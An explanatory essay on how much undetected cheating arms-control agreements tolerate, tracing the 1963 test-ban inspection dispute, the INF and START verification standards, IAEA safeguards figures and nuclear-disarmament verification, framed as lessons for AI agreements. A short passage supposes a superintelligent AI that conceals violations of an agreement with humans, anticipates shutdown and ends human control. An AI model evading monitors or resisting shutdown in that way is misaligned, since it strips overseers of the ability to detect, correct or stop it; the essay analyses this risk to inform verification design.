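# Acceptable risk of undetected violation in agreements where one violation could be fatal

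## What is the residual risk in an agreement, and when is it existential?

An agreement's residual risk is the risk of harm that remains because one party might violate the agreement and the others might fail to notice or stop it. Governments have accepted this risk for as long as they have signed arms-control treaties. The problem is harder for agreements about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a single violation might permanently end human control over the future.

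The argument over how much residual risk to accept was unusually open in early 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could detect tremors from abroad but could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Each visit would bring foreigners into a closed country. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a joint letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. They pointed out that the West had already come down from about twenty inspections, and wrote that the remaining gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning."

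*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is broadly right, though the American number rested on more calculation than this suggests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the figure of twenty to a plan to inspect 20% of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. Seismology provided the count of tremors, but someone had to choose the percentage. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that seismologists had more than halved an earlier estimate of Soviet earthquakes, which allowed the cut to seven. He also told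 the senators that no particular number was the key to an effective treaty. Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiator to settle at five.

Even the count of suspicious tremors depended on judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) started from 170 shallow tremors a year, removed 20 that seismologists could recognize as earthquakes, and treated the other 150 as suspect. They refused to exclude tremors by location, because if the Americans ignored the Arctic, the Soviets would know to test there. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the senators that his staff had also begun with about 170. They removed tremors that were out at sea, too deep, or whose first motion was in the wrong direction for an explosion, which left 30 to 40. At a White House meeting that February, according to notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record,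 February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used a figure of about 60 and thought that six to ten inspections would rule out a significant test.

The chance of detection depends heavily on which count of suspicious tremors is used. Suppose the Soviets hid six tests in one year and the inspectors picked seven suspicious tremors at random. The chance of picking at least one test would be about 54% if there were 60 such tremors and about 25% if there were 150. With three inspections, the chances would be about 28% and 12%, respectively. A seismologist could help calculate these chances but could not tell a president whether 54% was enough.

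The Soviet offer of three inspections was not based on such calculations. Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* put the American request at eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he was conceding two or three solely to reach an agreement. Rusk thought this was because the Soviets could learn of secret tests in an open society like the United States without sending inspectors, so inspection was mostly a disadvantage to them. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. His number limited how much inspectors could discover, and in July he withdrew even that offer, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks recounts. The treaty that the three governments signed in August did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that had required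 inspectors.

### The terms

A violation is an act that the agreement forbids, whether or not anyone notices it. Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping the agreement. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), separates the two. Analysts first collect and process data, then decide whether an unusual event was a violation, and then officials decide how much it matters. The work gets more political at each stage, so people can usually agree on what a seismograph recorded well before they agree on what it means.

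Detection probability, written d, is the chance that monitors notice an attempted violation while there is still time to act. Daley gives the example of monitors who discover a forbidden AI training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it. This counts as a missed violation because the monitors found it too late to act.

A detection probability is normally a product of several smaller ones. Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, a staff paper of 1963 for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, lists four that McNamara had set out for an underground test:

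- the instruments register the explosion;
- the monitors select it for inspection from among all the other tremors;
- the area they search includes the test site;
- the inspectors, once in the right area, find the evidence.

If each of these steps works seven times in ten, all four work only 24% of the time. The 54% above is for the second step alone. The third step was a real worry in 1963. The Joint Chiefs cited an estimate that a search area of 700 square kilometers would contain the true site two times in three, while the arms-control agency was proposing areas of at most 500 square kilometers. Smith applied a Pentagon colleague's data to all four steps and calculated a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections a year on fairly conservative assumptions, and a 3 in 100 chance with six inspections on fairly liberal ones. He doubted that the American public would find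 either figure convincing.

A false alarm is a finding of violation against a party that is complying. Monitors can nearly always catch more violations by lowering their threshold for suspicion, but this also causes more false alarms. The SIPRI study treats this trade-off as unavoidable. It also points out that even careful analysis tends to end in a probability. For example, if a treaty forbids increasing an existing missile's payload by more than 5%, analysts can establish a change that small with only about 50% confidence. Someone must then decide whether to accuse the other side on that evidence.

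Even if an accusation is correct, the other parties must still act on it. The response probability, r, is the chance that they stop a violation they have noticed in time. Multiplying r by the detection probability, d, gives the stopping probability, q = d × r, which is the chance that the other parties both notice an attempted violation in time and stop it. Residual risk is the risk of harm from violations that remains after this monitoring and response.

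### What makes the risk existential

A hidden Soviet test in 1963 would have given Soviet designers some weapons data. The United States would still have had its arsenal and laboratories, and Rusk told senators that the country would stay ready to resume testing. If the treaty had turned out badly, the government could have left it and tried something else.

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. After either outcome, nobody could study what went wrong, demand better inspections and sign a new treaty. The kind of violation that could lead to one of these outcomes is a decisive violation, meaning one that, if not stopped, permanently removes the other party's power to respond.

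A decisive violation need not be existential, however. If one state secretly built an AI that let it permanently dominate its rival, humans would still be in charge of the world. The outcome would be existential if the winner could not control the AI, or if the conflict killed everyone. People who discuss AI treaties sometimes treat a decisive loss as an existential one, though the chances of the two may be very different.

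Two kinds of agreement are relevant here. The first is between states, about building AI. Daley's test case is a pact between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. The parties are governments that have known each other for a long time and have much to lose. They would mostly be monitoring physical things: chips, power supply, and data centers. A government that found a violation could respond as states ordinarily do, starting with tougher inspections or trade penalties.

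The other kind of agreement is between humans and a superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and concealment. The humans might offer the AI resources or continued operation in return for leaving human control in place. They would then have to monitor a party that is better than they are at working out what the monitors can see. The AI could also foresee their main response, which is to shut it down. So d and r could both be much lower than between states, and a successful violation is more likely to be existential because the agreement is about who controls the future.

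The kinds can overlap, because a state that breaks a treaty by training a forbidden system may soon need an agreement of the second kind with that system.

### The formula

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

**residual risk = v × (1 − d × r) × h**

Here v is the chance that a party attempts a violation during the life of the agreement, and h is the chance that an unstopped violation is decisive. The bracket is the chance that an attempt is not stopped. For an estimate of existential risk, h should count only decisive violations that end in extinction or permanent loss of human control.

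Suppose v = 0.1, d = 0.95, r = 0.8 and h = 0.5. These values are illustrative and do not describe any actual or proposed agreement. In 1,000 such agreements, a party attempts a violation in 100. The monitors notice 95 of these attempts in time, and the other parties stop 76 of those. The remaining 24 attempts succeed, 5 because nobody noticed them in time and 19 because the other parties could not stop them. Half of the 24 are decisive, which makes 12 disasters in 1,000 agreements, or a residual risk of 1.2%. Missed violations contribute 0.25 percentage points of this risk, and violations noticed but not stopped contribute 0.95.

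Nearly four fifths of the risk comes from violations that the monitors caught. Perfect monitoring (d = 1) would lower the total only to 1.0%, because the response would still fail to stop one attempt in five. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 with the same monitoring would lower it to about 0.73%. Other inputs would shift the balance, but the example shows why an agreement shouldn't be judged by its detection probability alone. The negotiators of 1963 argued mostly about detection, and the SIPRI study largely leaves response aside as a separate subject. Setting response aside is reasonable when a late or clumsy response still does some good, but such a response does none after a decisive violation.

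The formula is crude in some important ways. It treats the four numbers as independent, but v depends on d and r, because a party that expects to be caught and stopped has less reason to attempt a violation. More sensitive monitoring may raise d but lower r, if officials who have investigated a dozen earthquakes hesitate when a real explosion occurs. The formula also omits the harm done by false alarms, although a wrongful accusation could wreck an agreement that was working. The result also depends on the period v covers. If 0.1 were the chance of an attempt in each year, the 1.2% would also be yearly, and over twenty years the risk would come to about 21%. A residual risk of any size still has to be compared with the baseline risk, which is the risk of the same catastrophe if the parties refuse the agreement.

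The formula is crude, but it shows what the Kennedy administration was relying on. At Smith's detection probability of 1 in 100, almost every attempted violation would go undetected, so the residual risk is close to v × h. Rusk could defend such a treaty only by arguing that h was close to zero. He did so, telling the senators that tests small enough to escape detection would not significantly alter the military balance, which is the core of what arms controllers came to call adequate verification. Smith was not sure that this was true. He added that if it was, inspections were unnecessary and the Soviets had been right that the Americans wanted them for political reasons.

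## How did arms control decide how much undetected cheating to tolerate?

Rusk argued in 1963 that a nuclear test too small to detect was also too small to matter. During the 1960s and 1970s, American officials turned this argument into a general standard for arms-control treaties. They considered a treaty adequately verifiable if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change the balance that the treaty protects. Officials accepted that smaller violations might go unnoticed.

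### From "adequate" to "effective"

The standard took shape around the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Allan Krass's chapter *The politics of verification*, in SIPRI's 1985 study, connects the standard with the belief that each country's arsenal existed mainly to deter the other from attacking. Each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, and some extra missiles on one side would not change that, so monitors did not have to find every missile.

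When Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, explained the standard of "adequate" verification to the Senate, one senator asked how Mrs. Brown would feel if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered." Krass took this answer seriously because, without an agreed meaning of "adequate," the alternative was no arms control. He also thought the senator had confused how a party behaves with how well others can check its behavior. A treaty that forbids every extra missile can be worth signing even if monitors might miss a few.

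Krass described three American schools of thought on verification. The substantive school asked whether a violation would matter militarily. The legalistic school treated a treaty as a contract, so that every breach counted. The metaphysical school presumed that the Soviets were cheating unless someone could prove they were not, which no monitoring system can do. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations mixed substantive and legalistic views, but leaned toward the substantive when they asked the Senate to ratify treaties. Krass placed the Reagan administration between the legalistic and the metaphysical.

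Reagan's officials replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out two principles, which the SIPRI chapter reprints. The administration would first decide which limits mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them, even if satellites and other national means of monitoring were not enough. It would also keep the old test of detecting real threats in time, and add a requirement that provisions make ambiguous situations less likely.

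The demand was reasonable, since even a false accusation can damage trust. But negotiators can't remove all ambiguity, so someone still has to decide how much to accept. Krass asked, half-jokingly, when verification becomes "adequately effective," and he dismissed the new word as mostly symbolic. Two years later the administration defended its own treaty with a standard very close to the old one.

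### Hidden missiles and the INF treaty

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, which required the United States to eliminate 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,836. The most important was the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach targets across Europe and Asia.

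A week later Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, defended the treaty at the National Press Club in Washington. He said that by effective verification Reagan meant that the United States should be able to establish whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and detect any such violation "in time to respond as necessary." The text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010), by the former American arms-control official Christopher Ford, quotes a fuller version of Nitze's definition, in which a timely response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation." The United States therefore had to be able to take away whatever the Soviets had gained from a violation, not just notice it and protest.

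The treaty gave American inspectors the right to count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, visit former bases at short notice and monitor the output of the plant that had assembled the SS-20. Nitze acknowledged that this did not guarantee that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory. It accepted some uncertainty about Soviet missiles to protect its own secrets. The SIPRI chapter quotes William Colby, a former CIA director, who had made the same point when he told a senator that he doubted the aircraft company Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

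Nitze still thought the treaty was acceptable because a hidden missile would be of little use. The Soviets could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain bases for it without the Americans noticing. He repeated the argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on January 28, 1988. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a *Washington Times* report (Belcher, 1988), he told the senators that no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles, but that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability." Without flight tests, he said, they would come to doubt their own missiles.

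The Soviets might have been hiding hundreds of missiles. They had declared 650 SS-20s. According to a *New York City Tribune* report in the CIA file, the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had estimated 550 to 600 before the declaration and raised their estimate to 700 after it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200, and a draft estimate for the whole intelligence community was 950. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the DIA's director to lower his figure and that the director had refused. Jesse Helms, the Republican senator who led the opposition to the treaty, said the Soviets might be hiding up to 300 missiles and suggested, as Belcher reported, that someone had "cooked" the books. Nitze agreed that the agencies' estimates varied but said the Soviet figures were broadly within their range.

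At three warheads each, the 300 hidden missiles Helms described could carry 900 warheads. That is more than half the 1,667 Soviet warheads that, by a Senate staff estimate, the treaty would remove from front-line service. Nitze could not call this a small violation, so he had to argue that the missiles would become unusable. That argument is stronger after ten years than after ten months, because at first the Soviets would still have trained crews and recently tested missiles.

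For that early period the West relied on its other weapons. Nitze said in his speech that about 4,000 nuclear warheads would remain in Europe for its defense. He also told the senators that the Soviets could lawfully aim long-range missiles at the same European targets, though he thought this a waste of expensive weapons. Opponents cited this possibility as a reason to reject the treaty, but if they were right, it also meant that the Soviets had less to gain from hiding an SS-20.

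James Baker, secretary of state under the next president, George H. W. Bush, widened the definition during the negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Ford quotes him as saying that effective verification must also detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security." Baker wanted monitors to notice a pattern of small violations before the total became significant, which Nitze's wording did not require.

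This was a harder task, because monitors are worst at detecting small violations, such as a slight increase in a missile's payload. START also limited the number of weapons, whereas the INF treaty had banned a whole class. Monitors can prove a violation of a ban by finding one missile in the wrong place, but they have to count weapons to check a numerical limit. Nitze had said that START would therefore need more extensive inspections. Ford calls the combined definition the Nitze-Baker standard and considers it the closest thing to an official test that anyone has offered.

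### Why officials could live with missed violations

The standard made sense as long as small violations did not matter, monitors could detect large ones in time, and the other side could respond. All three conditions held fairly well for the superpowers' nuclear arsenals.

Ford illustrates the tolerance for small violations with the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. If Russia secretly deployed 1,566, it would exceed the limit by 1%, and American security would probably not suffer much. The SIPRI chapter gives a more startling example, a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its proponents would have called verification adequate if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard would have allowed a violator 1% a year, which was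 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of plutonium. Krass calculated that this was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons.

He could hardly imagine such an amount upsetting the strategic balance, but saw that it would be hard to explain to the public. Brown, the former defense secretary, said that a president who called this adequate would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*. Krass also pointed out that, besides making the material, a violator would have to build the weapons, provide missiles or aircraft to carry them and work them into its military plans, all in secret.

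Those further steps were the main reason to expect monitors to detect a large violation in time. Monitors who missed the uranium might still see the missile tests or, failing that, the bases. The SIPRI study concluded in 1985 that neither superpower could seek a significant military advantage without a high risk of discovery. It also warned that this was becoming less true, because new weapons such as cruise missiles were smaller, more mobile and harder to tell apart. It recommended banning tests of such weapons, since a limit on them could be nearly impossible to verify after deployment.

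The United States also had much of its response ready before any violation took place. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, held that the main purpose of strategic nuclear weapons was to deter the other side from using its own. According to the SIPRI chapter, it follows that a country with a secure ability to retaliate can tolerate even rather large shifts in the balance. A retaliatory force also protects a country against violations that monitors miss. In the formula for residual risk, h, the chance that an unstopped violation is decisive, was therefore very low, so officials could accept a detection probability well below 100%.

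### The IAEA's numbers

American officials never set a number for "militarily significant" that would apply to every treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to be more precise, because its inspectors needed to know how many containers to open and how often. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. The inspectors' task is to detect, in a timely way, whether significant quantities of that material have been diverted to weapons or unknown purposes.

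In a booklet on the aims and limits of this system, the IAEA (1983) set out the figures it had provisionally adopted in the late 1970s. A significant quantity was 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This was roughly what a state would need for one bomb, including manufacturing losses. Inspectors aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. They also aimed to detect a diversion in about the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. This was seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that was already metal, and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. The agency acknowledged that policy, as well as physics, had helped determine these figures.

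Most of them are still in use. The IAEA (2022) revised its official glossary of safeguards terms, which it had last published in 2001. The three sets of figures compare as follows:

| | 1983 booklet | 2001 glossary | 2022 glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity, plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Significant quantity, uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| Conversion time from metal | 7–10 days | 7–10 days | 7–10 days |
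| Detection probability used in planning | 90–95% | 90% (high) or 20% (low) | 90%, 50% or 20% |
| False-alarm probability | under 5% | 5% or less | small, for example 1% |

The main change is in the detection probability. The old target of 90% or more is now the highest of three common settings, and inspectors can plan some checks to have only a 20% chance of finding a diversion.

The current glossary also gives the formula for deciding how many items to check, and it makes the cost of certainty clear. Let N be the number of containers in a store, D the number from which a state must take material to get a significant quantity, and β the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept. The IAEA then has them check this many containers at random:

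**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up**

Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a state empties four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. If the inspectors' instruments are always accurate, they must check 44 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. They must check 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. They would have to check 97 to be certain, so accepting one miss in ten saves more than half the work.

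These probabilities apply only to material the state has declared and inspectors can count and measure. The IAEA said in 1983 that it had no way to calculate the overall detection probability at a plant where inspectors also relied on cameras and seals. Its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities. The agency was also short of money, and in 1981 it carried out only about 54% of the inspection work it had agreed with governments.

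The limits of measurement also affected the goals at large plants. Measurements at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases were uncertain by around 1%, which can come to more than a significant quantity. At a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium, the agency set its goal at up to five significant quantities, because it thought a target nobody could meet would be unreasonable. Unlike Nitze, who accepted violations he thought would do no harm, the agency accepted some because its instruments could not detect them. This was partly excusable, because a state would still have to enrich the uranium further, or make plutonium from it in a reactor, and inspectors might catch it then.

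### Cochran's objection

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the IAEA's goals did not meet its own definition of timely. The agency's 2001 glossary gave inspectors one month to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, but a state that started with either material as metal could finish bomb components in seven to ten days. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called the difference "puzzling."

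Cochran checked the shorter figure against the Hiroshima bomb. By his estimate, the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge did not have enough uranium for the bomb until about July 14, 1945. Aircraft left New Mexico with the last components on July 26. He allowed two days to move the metal to Los Alamos and concluded that workers there had made the last components in nine days or less. A modern state with its other bomb parts ready could probably do the same.

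The one-month detection goal may follow from the IAEA's 1983 statement that detection times should be of the same "order of magnitude" as conversion times, which a footnote defined as a factor of one to three. For a conversion time of ten days, that allows about a month. The agency also had a practical reason not to insist on ten days. Inspectors can take a full inventory only if the operator shuts the plant down and cleans it out, which often takes longer than ten days, so a plant that did this every ten days would never produce anything. In 1983 the agency aimed for a detection time of two to three weeks for these materials, partly by taking smaller inventories while the plant was running. By 2001 the goal was a month, according to the IAEA glossary.

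These reasons explain the one-month goal but do not make it timely. The best defense of the agency is that seven to ten days is a worst case, which assumes that the material is already metal and that the state has built and tested everything else it needs. For pure plutonium compounds the 2022 glossary gives one to three weeks, which a one-month goal exceeds by less. In 1983 the agency also thought a sudden diversion was unlikely, because a state that wanted a bomb could lawfully leave the treaty on three months' notice. But a government willing to hide its bomb parts might not want to give that notice.

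Cochran also objected that even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon, a problem that a faster inspection schedule would not solve. It was not long enough for the agency's staff to write a report, its board to consider it and the board to inform the United Nations Security Council. Nitze's standard required a response that denied the violator the benefit of cheating, so the system could fail that standard even if inspectors met every goal. The agency had no power to stop a violator, and it had admitted in 1983 that governments were very reluctant to say in advance what penalties they would impose.

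Cochran also argued, less convincingly, that the significant quantities were about eight times too large. An eightfold cut would bring plutonium down to 1 kilogram, but in his own table only a highly skilled designer could make a weapon with so little, and it would yield one kiloton. A designer of low skill who wanted 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, would need 6 kilograms, which is not far below the agency's 8. A cut would also require more inspection. In the store of 100 containers, a single container would hold more than a significant quantity, so inspectors would have to check 90 instead of 44 for the same 90% chance of detection.

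How much undetected cheating is tolerable depends on who is cheating. The tonne of plutonium a year that verification of the production ban might have missed is 125 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Krass thought it would hardly affect the balance between the superpowers, while for most other countries a single significant quantity could be a serious matter. The IAEA also noted that the loss of 8 kilograms might have considerable political and local military importance in a state without nuclear weapons, but would mean almost nothing in a state that already had them.

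### Who decides what is significant?

If the importance of a violation depends on the military situation, people who disagree about the military situation will disagree about verification. Krass went further, arguing in the conclusion of the SIPRI study that disputes over verification are very often substitutes for disputes over military doctrine. People who thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack found SALT easy to verify, because few violations could threaten deterrence. But others thought a small lead in weapons brought political power, and they found SALT hard to verify because they thought even a small violation mattered.

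His best evidence was the record of the SALT agreements. Three administrations reported that Soviet compliance was excellent, and the Reagan administration rejected that judgment using the same evidence. He also described cases in which officials seemed to use verification as an excuse. Smith wrote that President Nixon told the SALT delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, and that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept inspection.

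The INF debate also offers some support for Krass's claim. A *Christian Science Monitor* report in the CIA file said that critics seemed to be using the hearings to influence the coming START treaty, though conservatives denied that they wanted to stop it. But the claim does not explain everything, because the CIA and the DIA also disagreed on a matter of fact, with estimates of the number of SS-20s that differed by several hundred missiles. Doctrine determined only whether 300 hidden missiles would matter. Krass was also a party to the argument, since he openly sided with the substantive school.

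The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made a related argument in her 1999 book, also called *The Politics of Verification*: adequacy is a political settlement that experts cannot discover by technical means. Much of this history fits her view, including the haggling over three or seven inspections in 1963. Carlucci's assurance that START would let American inspectors visit any suspect missile site also fits, because he was promising worried senators that the uncertainty they were accepting in one treaty would not become the rule for the next. But a settlement still has to be consistent with the facts. If untested missiles had stayed reliable for decades, Nitze's case for the INF treaty would have been much weaker, whatever the senators had agreed.

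One serious argument from critics of the standard was that marginal advantages do matter. An author quoted in the SIPRI chapter wrote that an imbalance in weapons could be as useful for "deterrence and coercion" as for fighting a war. On this view, a government that tolerates small violations may give way in a crisis, even if neither side fires a missile.

Another critic argued that if only the ability to retaliate matters, as the substantive school held, then none of the limits in the second SALT treaty was strategically significant, and the Soviets could have gained superiority without breaking any that mattered. This is a strong objection, because if nearly every violation is excusable, it is hard to explain why the limits were worth negotiating. Krass answered that most of the benefit of arms control lies in reducing tension and the risk of war, which nobody can measure. But if that is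 the benefit, even small violations do some harm, because they damage trust when the other side discovers them. Baker's concern with patterns of marginal violations makes more sense on this view than on a purely military one.

The critics' most practical complaint was that detecting violations did not stop them. "The Case Against the INF Agreement," an opinion article in the CIA file, noted that Reagan had issued six reports of Soviet treaty violations in four years, including significant violations of the treaty limiting missile defenses. The United States had not made the Soviets stop. The article concluded that verification was meaningless without compliance and that the administration had no program to enforce compliance. Supporters of the treaty partly agreed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, endorsed it but told senators that he expected the Soviets to cheat and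 that specific plans for a response were warranted.

In terms of the residual-risk formula, these critics were saying that r, the chance of stopping a violation after detecting it, was much lower than officials assumed. The opinion article proposed that NATO build missile defenses as insurance against Soviet cheating, and perhaps more sea- and air-based cruise missiles. These would have taken years to build, so even an opponent of the treaty was assuming that a Soviet violation would leave the West time to recover.

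## What happens to that standard when the first violation can be decisive?

American officials could tolerate hidden Soviet missiles because they had thousands of warheads of their own. Under a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons, no government would have that protection. States have never negotiated such a treaty in detail, but experts have argued for decades about whether anyone could verify one. Their debate is the closest detailed precedent for an agreement in which the first violation might be decisive.

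### Sixteen hidden warheads

Ford thought that 16 extra Russian warheads would hardly matter under a limit of 1,550, but that the same 16 would have "vast military import" if no other state had any. Even one might matter greatly if its owner could deliver it to any capital city. If inspectors overlooked 16 warheads in a disarmed world, their mistake could overturn the balance of power. Ford concluded that the acceptable margin of error would be "nearly zero" if no warheads were allowed.

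The margin also depends on who is in danger. Ford thought the United States might tolerate some doubt about a few warheads, but a country as small as Israel might not. A global treaty has to satisfy both, so the most vulnerable members lower the margin for everyone.

He allowed two exceptions. Good missile defenses could make a small hidden arsenal much less useful, and the former nuclear powers might be able to rebuild their own arsenals quickly. These would improve the response to a violation without helping inspectors find a warhead.

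Ford doubted that inspectors could come close to the necessary margin. A state can shield nuclear material so well that detectors find it only from a few feet away. In 2004 the US government concluded that even a ban on producing new material for weapons could not be effectively verified. Ford, who had been a US negotiator, heard a surprising number of foreign diplomats agree in private, though they were willing to settle for some verification and call it a success. That might be enough while states still had arsenals to fall back on, but he could not imagine governments relying on it for their security after giving those arsenals up.

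### What the accounts can't show

Inspectors could not search a whole country for warheads. Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, point out that an ordinary truck could carry dozens of them and a building the size of a family home could hold them. Inspectors would instead have to estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state had ever produced, subtract what it could show them or explain, and ask about the difference.

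James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a problem with this method in a 2009 talk published by the United Nations (2010). He expected the accounts to be uncertain by a few percent of everything a state had produced. Five percent of American highly enriched uranium is about 31 tonnes, enough for roughly 3,100 warheads, but IAEA inspectors normally try to detect the loss of 25 kilograms.

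Honest governments have such gaps too. *Verification issues*, a set of lecture slides by Acton, compares the plutonium that two governments should have had with what they measured. The United States was 2.8 tonnes short, which is 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Britain had 0.29 tonnes more than expected. Physical evidence can help, because the graphite in an old reactor shows roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. A test at Trawsfynydd in Wales gave 3.63 tonnes, plus or minus 0.19. That was an impressive result, but 0.19 tonnes of plutonium is enough for more than 20 bombs.

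Experts disagree about how much of this uncertainty a violator could exploit. Steve Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, calculated that a 5% error in the American or Russian accounts would cover about 5,000 weapons. Twelve years later he and Ivan Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, used the same 5% but estimated that the United States could hide 400 weapons and Russia 600. They assumed more material per weapon and, more importantly, that a violator could be confident of concealing only a fifth of the margin. They did not derive that fraction, and a bolder government might try for more. Their estimates for other countries were far lower: 20 for France, 10 each for China and Britain, one each for India, Israel and Pakistan, and none for North Korea.

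South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs in secret and announced this in 1993. IAEA inspectors could not rule out a hidden stock of more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They could have narrowed the uncertainty by testing some 600 cylinders of leftover uranium, but decided the extra confidence was not worth the expense. Few people objected. The government had opened its sites, handed over the uranium plant's handwritten operating records and let inspectors interview its staff. It was also moving toward majority rule and had no nuclear-armed enemy, so it had little reason to cheat. Acton doubted that this would work as easily elsewhere, because the remaining nuclear states have larger stocks, longer histories and stronger motives to keep something back.

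### Living with the doubt

Fetter accepted in 1998 that no inspection system could rule out a dozen or even a hundred "bombs in the basement." He still thought disarmament would be possible once governments believed that small-scale cheating was no longer "very likely or very important." He argued that if all the nuclear powers got along as well as the United States, Britain and France, nobody would worry about a few hidden bombs.

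He also listed precautions that would make a hidden bomb less valuable, such as defenses, promises to aid the victim of a nuclear attack, and an international force to punish the attacker. He saw that some of these were circular, because governments would rely on each other's promises only if they already thought the others were unlikely to cheat.

Fetter and Oelrich argued that a few hidden bombs would be nearly useless. A violator could not threaten anyone with a secret weapon without revealing it, and other states would then rebuild their arsenals within perhaps six months to two years. The violator would need dozens of weapons to hold off reprisals and prevent this rebuilding, and dozens more to cover losses. They therefore put a militarily significant violation at between several dozen and 100 deliverable weapons.

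Fetter and Oelrich drew their evidence from about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. That side prevailed in about three quarters of them, but almost always because its conventional forces were much stronger. Its losses included the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They found only one success that conventional strength could not explain, the Berlin crisis of 1948.

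That exception is awkward for Fetter and Oelrich because in 1948 the United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world, the same position a successful violator of an abolition treaty would hold. In most of the later crises, the nuclear state had to consider how other nuclear states would react. Fetter and Oelrich acknowledged that their historical record was not proof and that a disarmed world would differ from it in important ways.

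If 100 hidden weapons are significant, Fetter and Oelrich's own figures for possible hidden stocks, 400 and 600 weapons, fail the test for Russia and the United States. They agreed that these two countries were the main challenge and expected confidence to come slowly. It might increase significantly after 10 to 20 years, partly because modern warheads need fresh tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years. High confidence might take several decades. Until then, the treaty would depend heavily on how other states responded to a violation.

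Neither side has much faith in d, the term in the residual-risk formula for the chance of detecting a small hidden stock in time. Ford argues that h, the chance that an unstopped violation is decisive, rises steeply as lawful arsenals disappear. Fetter and Oelrich reply that h stays low because a few bombs can't defeat an alliance with strong conventional forces, and that r, the chance of stopping a detected violation, can be high if states prepare. The two positions partly overlap, since Ford's exceptions for defenses and rearmament are among the precautions that Fetter relied on.

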